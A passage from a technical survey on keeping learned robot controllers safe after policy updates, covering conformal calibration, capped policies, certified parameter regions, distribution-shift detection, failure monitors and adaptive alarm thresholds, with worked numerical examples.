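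Each radius is valid if κ < 1, but the proof that the radii converge requires κ < 1/3, because in the worst case the distance from the final radius shrinks in every round only if 2κ/(1−κ) is below 1. When the radius is shrinking, the corresponding factor in the proof is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for any κ < 1.

### Evidence from simulations

In the simulated car-and-pedestrian task, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a predictor that did not account for the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. They used 1,000 runs per round and aimed to keep at least 90% of runs inside the tube. Their method shrank the radius to about 0.78 while meeting that target. When they recalibrated each round without the extra margin, the share of runs inside the tube fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. When they calibrated only once,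 the radius was about 0.54 and almost every run left the tube.

In this simulation, the pedestrian left the expected path mainly by moving away from the car, so leaving the tube should not be counted as a collision. The result shows that the stated error rate can become badly wrong after an update, but not how often that would cause an accident.

A second simulation flew one quadcopter among five others. The method reduced the radius from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the quadcopter's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Here κ was 0.6, above the limit for proven convergence, but the radius still settled, perhaps because it started large and mostly had to shrink. All the methods, including those without the extra margin, avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions during joint training, so changes to one quadcopter's policy had little effect on them.

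Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) extended the method to control barrier functions in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. A control barrier function is positive inside a safe region and falls to zero at the region's edge. A filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while preventing the function from falling too fast. (A control Lyapunov function, the "CLF" of the title, serves a similar purpose for stability.) The filter relies on a model of the machine, so it needs a margin for the model's error. Conformal prediction can set this margin from recorded runs, but a new margin changes the commands and therefore the errors.

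They constructed an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The system is safe while its state x is at least zero. Under the original policy, which always sends the command −0.3, x only rises. The model has the effect of commands backwards, and its errors on these runs give a margin of about 1.34. To respect that margin, the filter switches to positive commands, which the model predicts will raise x but which actually lower it. Every run becomes unsafe and has a model error larger than the margin.

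The results were milder in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. The margin was meant to cover the model's error in at least 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8% of runs, recalibration without an allowance for the update in 87.2%, and the robust method in 99.8%. All three kept every run safe. The robust method's margin was wider than necessary, while the other two missed the target but happened to have enough slack to stay safe. In a task with an inverted pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

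Applying the same idea to a learned failure monitor would need a limit on how much an update can change the monitor's score for any run. If an update can lower scores by up to 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 has to drop to 0.3, which causes more false alarms. Such a limit may be hard to find, because a neural network's output can change sharply when its input changes slightly. A run that succeeded under the old controller may also fail under the new one, so a limit on how far each run's score moves doesn't by itself control the share of failures that the monitor misses. This approach seems easiest to justify when the score has a physical meaning, such as a distance.

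### Holding the controller back

Instead of widening the margin, an engineer can restrict the new controller to behaviour that the old data can test. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average rate of harm is within a tolerance α, and an improved but untested policy $\pi_t$. They cap the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities at β and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

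$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

The capped policy matches the safe policy if the cap is low enough and the new policy if it is high enough. Suppose a robot chooses one of three speeds. The safe policy picks slow, medium and fast with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while the new policy picks them with 20%, 30% and 50%. The accident rates at these speeds are 0.1%, 1% and 10%, but the engineer doesn't know them.

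| Cap β | Slow | Medium | Fast | Accident rate | Effective size of 1,000 old decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.28% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.70% | 623 |
| 5 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 1.49% | 234 |
| 50 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5.32% | 38 |

With a cap of 5, the old data are equivalent to 234 decisions from the restricted policy, compared with 38 from the unrestricted one. In this example, the cap makes the new policy less risky and the estimate of its risk more reliable.

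The method tries caps from lowest to highest. For each cap, it reweights the harm recorded under the safe policy and adds an allowance for the next decision, which it assumes will cause the greatest possible harm. It selects the last cap before the total first exceeds α. In the example, the total for a cap of 5 would typically be about 2.4%, which is acceptable if α is 3%.

The order of the search matters. If an engineer estimated the risk of every candidate and then picked the boldest one that looked safe, the choice would favour candidates whose risk the data happened to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm under their chosen policy is at most

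$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where B is the greatest possible harm from one decision and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration example were different. The guarantee requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so their implementation approximates them.

Rejection sampling enforces the cap when the controller acts. The new policy proposes an action, and the controller accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$ and otherwise draws another. With a cap of 5, the robot always accepts slow and medium but accepts fast only one time in ten. It accepts 55% of proposals overall, so each decision takes about 1.8 proposals on average.

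The same method could limit a blocker's misses. The harm would be 1 if the blocker lets a dangerous proposed action through, and 0 otherwise. The cap would then limit how often the controller chooses poorly tested actions, so that the blocker's old record remains useful.

*Conformal Policy Control* reports no experiments on robots. In one experiment, the policy chose which data points to add to a training set, subject to an artificial rule about which were allowed. The method kept violations to the 20% target on three datasets while reducing prediction error. One dataset describes the movement of a robot arm, but the task was only to predict numbers from a table. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules. Performance improved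 slightly at tolerances above 60%, which is far too loose for a safety limit but reasonable when a bad proposal only wastes a test. A further experiment tested a related method on false claims in answers to medical questions, but that method filters claims and doesn't change the policy.

### Why long tasks are harder

In the formula for the capped policy, the probability of a situation x doesn't depend on the policy. That is reasonable for a stream of separate questions, but a robot's actions determine the situations it meets next. The ratio for a whole run is therefore the product of the ratios at every step, as it was for the skilled driver's recorded actions. With a limit of 1.1 per step, that product can reach about 13,800 over 100 steps.

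Most runs have a much smaller ratio, because a policy that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The ratio at each step is then 1.1 or 0.9. If each run has 100 steps, 1,000 old runs have an effective sample size of about 370 new runs, which is still useful, but if each has 500 steps, the effective sample size falls to about seven.

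The guarantee also has to allow for the largest possible weight, because the next run could have it. If 1,000 old runs have a total weight of about 1,000, a single new run with a weight of 13,800 would make up 93% of the combined total, and the estimated risk would exceed any reasonable tolerance. The ratio per step could average no more than about 1.016 if the ratio for a whole 100-step run is to stay below 5, which leaves little room to improve the controller.

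Rejection is also harder for a robot. A language model can generate a whole sequence and discard it before anyone uses it, but a robot can't take back the steps it has already taken if the run turns out to be too unlike the old ones. It could reject whole plans before carrying them out, but this would require accurate predictions of how the machine responds. If the controller is deterministic, the probability ratios may not exist.

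### Certifying a region of safe policies

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, point out the same weakness in SPoRt, an earlier method that caps the probability ratio at each step. SPoRt's limit on the probability of a violation grows with episode length until it is no longer useful. Their method, SafeAdapt, avoids ratios by checking every dangerous state directly.

SafeAdapt needs a rule that identifies the unsafe actions in each state. Starting from a safe policy, it computes a range for each network parameter so that any combination of values within those ranges gives a policy that acts safely. The controller can then train on a new task with any gradient-based method. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

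The certificate checks how much probability the policy gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If the safe actions together have more than 75% of the probability, at least one has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%. A controller that always takes the most probable action will therefore choose a safe one. Interval bound propagation calculates a lower bound on the safe actions' total probability anywhere within the ranges. This bound becomes looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified region smaller.

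The certificate covers every state that has an unsafe action, so it doesn't depend on how often the updated policy visits each one. Its assumptions are demanding: the number of states must be finite, the engineer must know which actions are unsafe, every state must have a safe action, and the starting policy must already be safe. The guarantee also applies only to the original task, and the certified region may not contain a good policy for the new task.

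Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes, and the holes move in the new task. After ordinary retraining, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the original task's dangerous states, but only 10% of its runs in that task were safe. A method that penalised changes to important parameters raised these figures to 94% and 60%, and SafeAdapt kept both at 100%. All three methods solved the new task. On larger grids, SafeAdapt remained safe in the original task, but its performance on the new task dropped modestly on the 8-by-8 grid.

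The gap between 88% and 10% also shows why it matters which states the agent visits, because a few mistakes can ruin most runs if they lie on the agent's usual route. SafeAdapt is less useful for a learned blocker than it seems, though. An engineer who already has a correct rule for every state could use that rule as the blocker, and if the rule comes from a learned classifier, the certificate won't account for the cases the classifier misses.

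### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can run the new controller under supervision, and on how long its tasks are.

| Situation | Suitable remedy | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised runs are affordable and the classifier doesn't affect behaviour | Freeze the controller and recalibrate | Whether there are enough failures to limit misses |
| Runs are cheap, labels are expensive, and correct labels don't depend on the policy | Reweight the old labels | Effective sample size, especially in the zones with most weight |
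| Updates are small, deviations fade and the score changes smoothly | Widen the margin | Whether $\beta_T$ is small enough for a usable threshold |
| Decisions are separate, action probabilities are known and a safe policy exists | Cap the new policy | The largest weight and the number of rejected proposals |
| States are few and someone can list the unsafe actions | Certify a region of policies | Whether the region contains a policy good enough for the new task |

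Some updates don't fit any of these rows. For example, a legged robot that has just learned to run has long episodes, hits the ground abruptly and reaches states that its earlier versions never did. Its old threshold can be a starting point for supervised tests, but the old error rate should not count as evidence that the robot is safe without supervision.

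## Detecting harmful shift after deployment

A threshold that passed its supervised tests can still become unreliable after deployment because cameras slip, goods change, and some controllers keep learning. An operator can look for problems in the inputs, the controller's behaviour and the outcomes of its actions. Inputs and behaviour are easy to record at every step, but only outcomes show directly whether the classifier makes more mistakes than before.

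| Signal | Example | Labels needed in service | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Distance between reference states and recent ones | None | Familiar states whose correct label has changed |
| Behaviour | Disagreement between successive plans | None | A controller that is consistently wrong |
| Outcomes | Audit of a random sample of decisions | Some | Rare errors, until the sample is large |

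### Measuring a change in the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares two sets of values of a single quantity, such as speed. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{reference}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x) \right|.$$

If 90% of the reference speeds are below 1 metre per second but only 40% of the recent ones are, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.5. The statistic is computed on one quantity at a time, so it can miss a new combination. For example, high speeds and short gaps may each be as common as before but now occur together.

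Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole states. It uses a similarity score k, which is near 1 for two states that are close together and near 0 for two that are far apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here x and x′ are reference states, and y and y′ are recent ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel out.

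Both measures need a batch of recent states. The Mahalanobis distance works on a single state, so it can raise an alarm at once. It usually takes a network's internal features e and measures how far they are from the reference mean μ, relative to the usual spread Σ:

$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)}.$$

If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 counts as 10 when the feature's standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.1 when it is 10.

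### Relating distance to performance at a road junction

None of these distances has a natural alarm level, so an operator has to find out how much performance falls as the distance grows. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, tried this with traffic lights at a junction in Orem, Utah. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using the traffic counted between 7 and 8 am one Tuesday, and tested it on three other hours of the same day. Their distance is the largest change in the share of vehicles making any one of eight groups of movements. (They call this a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, although their formula compares the shares directly and not the cumulative curves.)

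| Hour | Distance from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

The two afternoon hours are almost equally far from the training hour, but travel time at 5 pm is twice as long as at the other. The number of vehicles also differed between the hours, so Tonguz and Taschin varied it separately from the shares in 91 artificial scenarios. On average, a rise of 0.02 in the distance reduced throughput by 3.7% and lengthened travel time by 42%. An extra 500 vehicles an hour reduced throughput by 4.3% and lengthened travel time by 76%.

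The suggested rule is for a transport department to stop using the controller when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. That rule would have kept the controller running between 9 and 10 am, when travel time had already tripled. The distance uses only shares and ignores traffic volume, so an operator would have to monitor both distance and volume. The slopes come from one simulated junction and one trained controller.

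Monitoring at least one input that the controller has little or no influence over helps to separate shift caused by the controller from shift caused by the outside world. Traffic lights have little influence on which way drivers want to go, so a change in the shares of drivers going each way probably comes from the outside world. Queue lengths are harder to interpret because they would also change if the controller improved.

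### Why an unfamiliar state may be harmless

When the warehouse robot learned to reach the far racks, the share of time it spent at the dock fell from 90% to 20%, a distance of 0.70 by the same measure. That distance does not depend on the classifier's error rates. The classifier misjudges 40% of far-rack states, and its average error is 21.7%. If it misjudged only 1% of them, its average error would be 2.2%, but an input monitor would raise the same alarm.

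A monitor that takes its reference data from an early controller will therefore flag a good controller as abnormal for as long as it performs well. If a fault made the robot spend 90% of its time at the dock again, as it did under the early controller, the distance from the reference data would return to zero and the alarm would stop.

Using runs of the current checkpoint as the reference removes the permanent alarm, but a small distance then means only that little has changed since those runs, and the classifier could already have been wrong. It makes sense to keep both references: the classifier's training data to show where it is extrapolating, and the runs that validated the current checkpoint to show whether conditions have changed since then.

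In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Agia (2026) tested whether novelty is a reliable sign of failure. Two simulated robots had learned to close a box, and Agia then gave them boxes of unfamiliar sizes and proportions. They still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every run, whether it succeeded or failed. In another task, in which a robot pushed a block into position, a detector of this kind did well because unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. The shift in these tests came from the objects, but shift caused by a better controller should produce the same kind of false alarm.

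Harmful shift can also occur without unfamiliar inputs. If a robot's gripper pads wear smooth, more grasps may fail while the camera images and planned movements look the same as before, so no measure of distance between inputs will detect the problem.

### Checking the controller's plans against each other

Agia built a monitor called Sentinel that tracks a policy's behaviour. It suits policies that plan several actions at a time. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out the first eight and then plan 16 more, so successive plans overlap by eight actions. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, something may be wrong.

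A policy that knows two good routes may pick either at random, so comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms. The method, called STAC, instead draws a batch of possible plans each time and measures the distance between the two batches over the moments they share, for example by maximum mean discrepancy. It adds up these distances during the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk.$$

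k is the number of actions carried out before replanning, and the two π terms are the old and new plans for the moments both plans cover. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, this method caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 93% of successes.

A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans. In tests made up mainly of such failures, STAC caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore adds a check on progress. It gives a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model then classifies the robot as failing or not. Each answer took 14 seconds on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect a stalled robot. The two checks together caught 93% of these failures,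 while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

In trials of a real robot tucking in a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With so few successes, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. STAC's threshold was also set from only ten successful runs, and conformal prediction needs at least 19 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

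Other groups had less success with STAC. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that its alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on vision-language-action policies, tested it with ten sampled plans per step on tasks kept out of the other detectors' training. The AUROC was 0.85 for one policy and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for another. Inconsistent plans seem to indicate failure in some policies but not in others.

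STAC compares a controller's successive plans with each other, so it does not flag a state just because it is new. However, its threshold applies only to the checkpoint it was set for, because an update that makes the plans more consistent also lowers the total scores.

Another behavioural signal is disagreement within an ensemble, measured as the standard deviation of the models' scores. As with the legged robot's safety critics, it can miss mistakes that the models share.

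### Failure detectors fitted before deployment

Some detectors learn from recorded runs before deployment and then stay fixed. FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu and colleagues, needs only successful runs. Its best version trains a network to convert observations from those runs into standard random noise. A new observation that converts into unusually large values is unlike those seen in successful runs. The alarm threshold varies during the run because some stages are naturally more variable than others.

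Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the best of several scores in each setting, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do a little worse. Each step took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans. If one run in 20 fails and a detector catches 75% of failures and passes 75% of successes, only about 14% of its alarms are real.

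In simulation, thresholds set under familiar conditions still worked well when the researchers shifted the camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. They worked badly on real robots when the towel was crumpled and had an unfamiliar object beside it, or when the towel was a new colour. Several detectors then flagged most runs, in some cases including nearly all the successes. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

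The detector in *SAFE* learns from failures as well as successes. The paper argues that a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks, so a detector should not treat every unseen task as a failure. A small network turns the policy's internal features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. The computation adds less than a millisecond. The paper compared it with distance-based detectors, which score how much closer the current features are to past failures than to past successes. These are the averages over four simulated settings:

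| Detector | AUROC on tasks used in training | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Cosine distance to nearest examples | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The three detectors are almost equally good on familiar tasks, so a test on familiar data would give an engineer no reason to prefer one. They differ only on new tasks. In the setting with the largest drop, the Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.884 on familiar tasks to 0.528 on new ones, close to chance, while SAFE fell from 0.895 to 0.848. The policies stayed fixed in these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about how well the detectors work after an update changes the internal features they use.

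### Testing for a rise in error

The alternative to looking for anything unusual is to test whether the classifier's error has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore benign changes. If the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, for instance, a test for any change will eventually detect it, but a model that separates the two classes well remains accurate. Their test compares two hypotheses:

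$$H_0: R_{\text{service}} \le R_{\text{validation}} + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: R_{\text{service}} > R_{\text{validation}} + \varepsilon.$$

R is the average loss, and ε is the rise that the operator will tolerate. The loss can be 1 for any wrong decision, or 1 for a miss and 0 for everything else. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to calculate an upper confidence limit on the validation error.
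2. In service, label a sample of decisions as they come in.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence limit on the average error in service.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than ε.

If the upper limit is 3% and ε is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the operator can be confident that the error in service exceeds 8%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often an operator checks. Ordinary confidence limits would not work here, because they assume a single test at a time fixed in advance. An operator who runs a fresh test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks.

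The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error is 2% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 12%, and the alarm limit is 7%. The running average does not pass 7% until another 10,000 labels arrive. A test that started at the jump might need only a few hundred. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. The operator then controls the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected detection delay varies inversely with the size of the rise in error.

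Engineers can avoid some of this delay by restarting the test whenever they update the controller, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 updates could produce one on average.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

True labels usually need a person, and a test that relies on them alone can be slow. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels predicted by a second model. At each step, a person labels n decisions and the second model labels those and N others. The estimated error is

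$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{\ell}_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_i\big),$$

where ℓ is the loss according to the true label, $\tilde{\ell}$ is the loss according to the predicted label, and η sets how much the estimate relies on predictions.

Suppose the second model reviews 1,500 of a blocker's decisions and marks 8% of them as wrong. On another 100 decisions, a person marks 10% as wrong and the second model marks 7%. With η = 1, the estimate is 8 + (10 − 7) = 11%. This correction removes the second model's bias on average, however inaccurate the model is, if the person's sample is random. A sample of only the decisions that set off an alarm would not be random.

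The predictions help only if the model tends to label the same decisions as wrong that the person does. Suppose each labels 10% of decisions as wrong, their labels have a correlation of 0.8, and each step has one true label and 15 predicted ones. At the best setting, η = 0.75, the variance of the estimate is 60% lower than with true labels alone. With no correlation, the best setting is η = 0, which ignores the predictions. A second model trained on the same early data as the classifier may well miss the same errors, and then its predictions would add little.

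The confidence limits are otherwise like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and the limit on false alarms still holds. But the estimate for a single step can now range from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence limits. Predictions speed up detection only when they reduce the variance enough to make up for the looser limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and 15 predicted labels per step. In one task, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures. In another, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and a larger model predicted whether its answers were right.

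| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with predicted labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The delay fell by 20% for images and 12% for questions. This saved about 40 true labels in the image task and 30 in the question task but required 11,400 and 7,500 predicted labels, which is worthwhile only if predictions take very few resources to produce. A method that used no true labels after deployment never raised an alarm in the image test. Better predictions shortened the delay further. In the question task, the alarm came at step 450 on average with the strongest of five labelling models and at step 509 with the weakest.

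The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which is high for a system that stops a machine. A stricter limit would lengthen the detection delays. The method also assumes that the sampled decisions are independent, and Zhang and colleagues leave robotics to future work. Consecutive moments of a robot's run are far from independent, so an operator would have to treat each episode as a single sample.

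### Counting errors by episode

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per step can be unworkable per episode. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-step episode is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Keeping this chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.005% per step.

In practice, alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring states are alike. If they come in bursts of 20 steps, the same per-step rate of 0.1% affects only about 5% of episodes. In the extreme, one episode in 1,000 could have an alarm at every step while the others had none. The per-step rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will stop, and the operator should count the episodes with at least one alarm.

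Clustering also reduces how much information an episode provides. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated running robot's rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. If the average correlation between any two steps is 0.1, then 1,000 steps provide about as much information as ten independent ones for estimating an average. A test that treated them as 1,000 independent steps would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in that average.

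Their solution is to learn the pattern of correlation, Σ, from past episodes and weight the rewards X accordingly:

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X.$$

The bold 1 is a row of ones, so the formula adds up the rewards after adjusting for how they vary together. The test raises an alarm if s is too low. To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor repeatedly draw episodes at random from the past record and calculate s for each draw. They draw whole episodes to preserve the correlations within each one. The test can raise an alarm before an episode ends, and it detected deterioration faster and more often than three alternatives. It requires a value at every step, so it suits rewards or other automatic measurements better than human audits. The controller must also stay fixed, so each update requires a new reference record. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 reference episodes, although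 300 gave reasonable results for the running robot.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nothing happens at the time to mark them. If a blocker misses a dangerous action once per 10,000 steps, the number of randomly chosen steps that someone must label for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000.$$

Reviewing 30,000 steps at 0.8 seconds each, the pace of the overseer in the Pong experiment, takes nearly seven hours. Detecting a change in the miss rate takes much longer. At the original rate, 30,000 steps contain three misses on average. An operator who raises the alarm at seven or more misses has a 3% chance of a false alarm if the rate is unchanged, and only a 39% chance of noticing if it has doubled.

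The operator's chance of finding a miss also depends on how the 30,000 steps are chosen. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, and one episode in 100 contains a group of ten misses while the rest contain none. Labelling every step of 30 episodes has a 26% chance of finding at least one miss. Labelling 100 random steps from each of 300 episodes has an 86% chance with the same number of labels.

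## Correcting the classifier and the controller in service

An operator with evidence that a classifier makes too many errors can respond in ways that range from switching controllers, which takes a moment, to training the controller further.

| Response | What it needs | What it can repair | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back to a safe controller | A controller that works in the current states | Immediate danger | The classifier's errors |
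| Move the threshold | Outcomes of successful episodes | The false-alarm rate | Ranking |
| Refit the last layer | The outcome of every episode | Ranking, if the features still separate failures from successes | Features that no longer do |
| Retrain the classifier | Stored labels and a new validation | Features and ranking | Gaps and errors in the labels |
| Adapt the controller | Feedback on its actions | The failures themselves | A classifier whose inputs change again |

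### Falling back and moving the threshold

A fallback controller takes effect at once and needs no new labels, but it has to work from whatever state the robot is in when it takes over. An arm holding a cup can usually stop where it is, while a running robot that freezes will fall. The operator also stops getting information about the original problem, because new recordings show where the fallback controller goes and how its episodes end.

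Moving the threshold is almost as easy, but it doesn't change the order of the scores. If a failure scores 0.4 and a success scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch the failure also raises a false alarm on the success. A new threshold is the right fix when all the scores have moved up or down but failures still score above successes.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that makes a small correction after every outcome. Their version adjusts the error rate that the threshold aims for, while later versions move the threshold itself. Jadhav and colleagues use it for failure monitors in this form:

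$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - \alpha\big).$$

Here τ is the threshold, M is the episode's highest score (limited to between 0 and 1), α is the target false-alarm rate and η is the step size. The term in bold is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 otherwise. The rule runs only after successful episodes, because an alarm is false only if the episode succeeds.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the values Jadhav and colleagues used, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes without an alarm offset one false alarm, so the threshold stops drifting only when one success in ten raises a false alarm.

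If the rule also ran after failures, every correct alarm would raise the threshold, and the alarm rate would settle at 10% of all episodes. If 40% of episodes failed, alarms could then catch at most a quarter of the failures. On one simulated set of tasks, updating after every episode cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but caught only 29% of failures. Updating only after successes gave a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and caught 94% of failures.

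The guarantee comes from adding up the threshold's moves. Over N successes, the threshold's net movement is η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. That movement is limited. Above 1, no score can set off the alarm, so the threshold falls. Below 0, every success sets it off, so the threshold rises. It therefore stays within a band of width 1 + η, and so

$$\left|\text{false-alarm rate} - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{1+\eta}{\eta N} \;=\; \frac{21}{N} \quad\text{at } \eta = 0.05.$$

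After 100 successes, the bound allows any false-alarm rate up to 31%. After 1,000, the rate must lie between 7.9% and 12.1%. Failures do not count towards N, so a robot that fails half the time needs about 2,000 episodes to reach 1,000 successes.

### Why the guarantee is a long-run average

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the bound holds while the controller changes and even while the monitor is learning. But it limits only the total number of false alarms, which may come in a burst. Over any stretch of successes, there can be up to 21 more false alarms than expected. In the worst case, the first 23 successes after an update all raise false alarms. The bound also does not limit misses.

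The rule can even stop a monitor from raising alarms for a while. If the threshold is at 0.9 and three successful episodes in a row trigger false alarms, the threshold rises to 1.035, above the highest possible score. The monitor cannot raise another alarm until eight more episodes succeed, however many fail in the meantime. Capping the threshold just below 1 would prevent this, but the proof would no longer apply.

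In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, the overall false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, close to the 10% target. When the lighting and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Between 45% and 78% of episodes failed in those conditions, leaving few successes to use for correcting the threshold.

A larger step makes the threshold adapt faster but leaves it less steady. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that with a constant step, the error rate at individual moments keeps returning to 0% and to 100%, even if the data never change. The theorem does not establish how often these swings occur, and with small steps some may be extremely rare. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the data are stable, the threshold settles at the right value.

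Shrinking steps make the rule slow to respond to a later change. If the step after t successes is $0.05\,t^{-0.6}$, it is about 0.0008 after 1,000 successes. Raising the threshold by 0.1 then takes about 140 false alarms, compared with three at a constant step of 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest returning to a larger step when a shift seems likely, and a controller update is an obvious time to do so.

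*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that part of this conflict is unavoidable. Even a perfectly set threshold produces a random number of false alarms. Over 10,000 successes at a rate of 10%, the total typically differs from 1,000 by about 30. The constant-step rule keeps the total within 21 of 1,000, so it has to offset chance variation by setting the threshold too high or too low. Gui and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee avoids this problem only if the deviation it permits shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) also gives bounds for shorter periods, without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.

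Gibbs and Candès first tested their rule on stock-market volatility. They showed results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a non-adaptive method had clearly failed on them. The adaptive rule kept the error rate over two-year periods about as close to 10% as chance would allow, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is good evidence that the rule can follow a gradual change, but a robot that could injure someone needs its error rate controlled over a much shorter period than two years of daily outcomes.

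### Refitting the last layer

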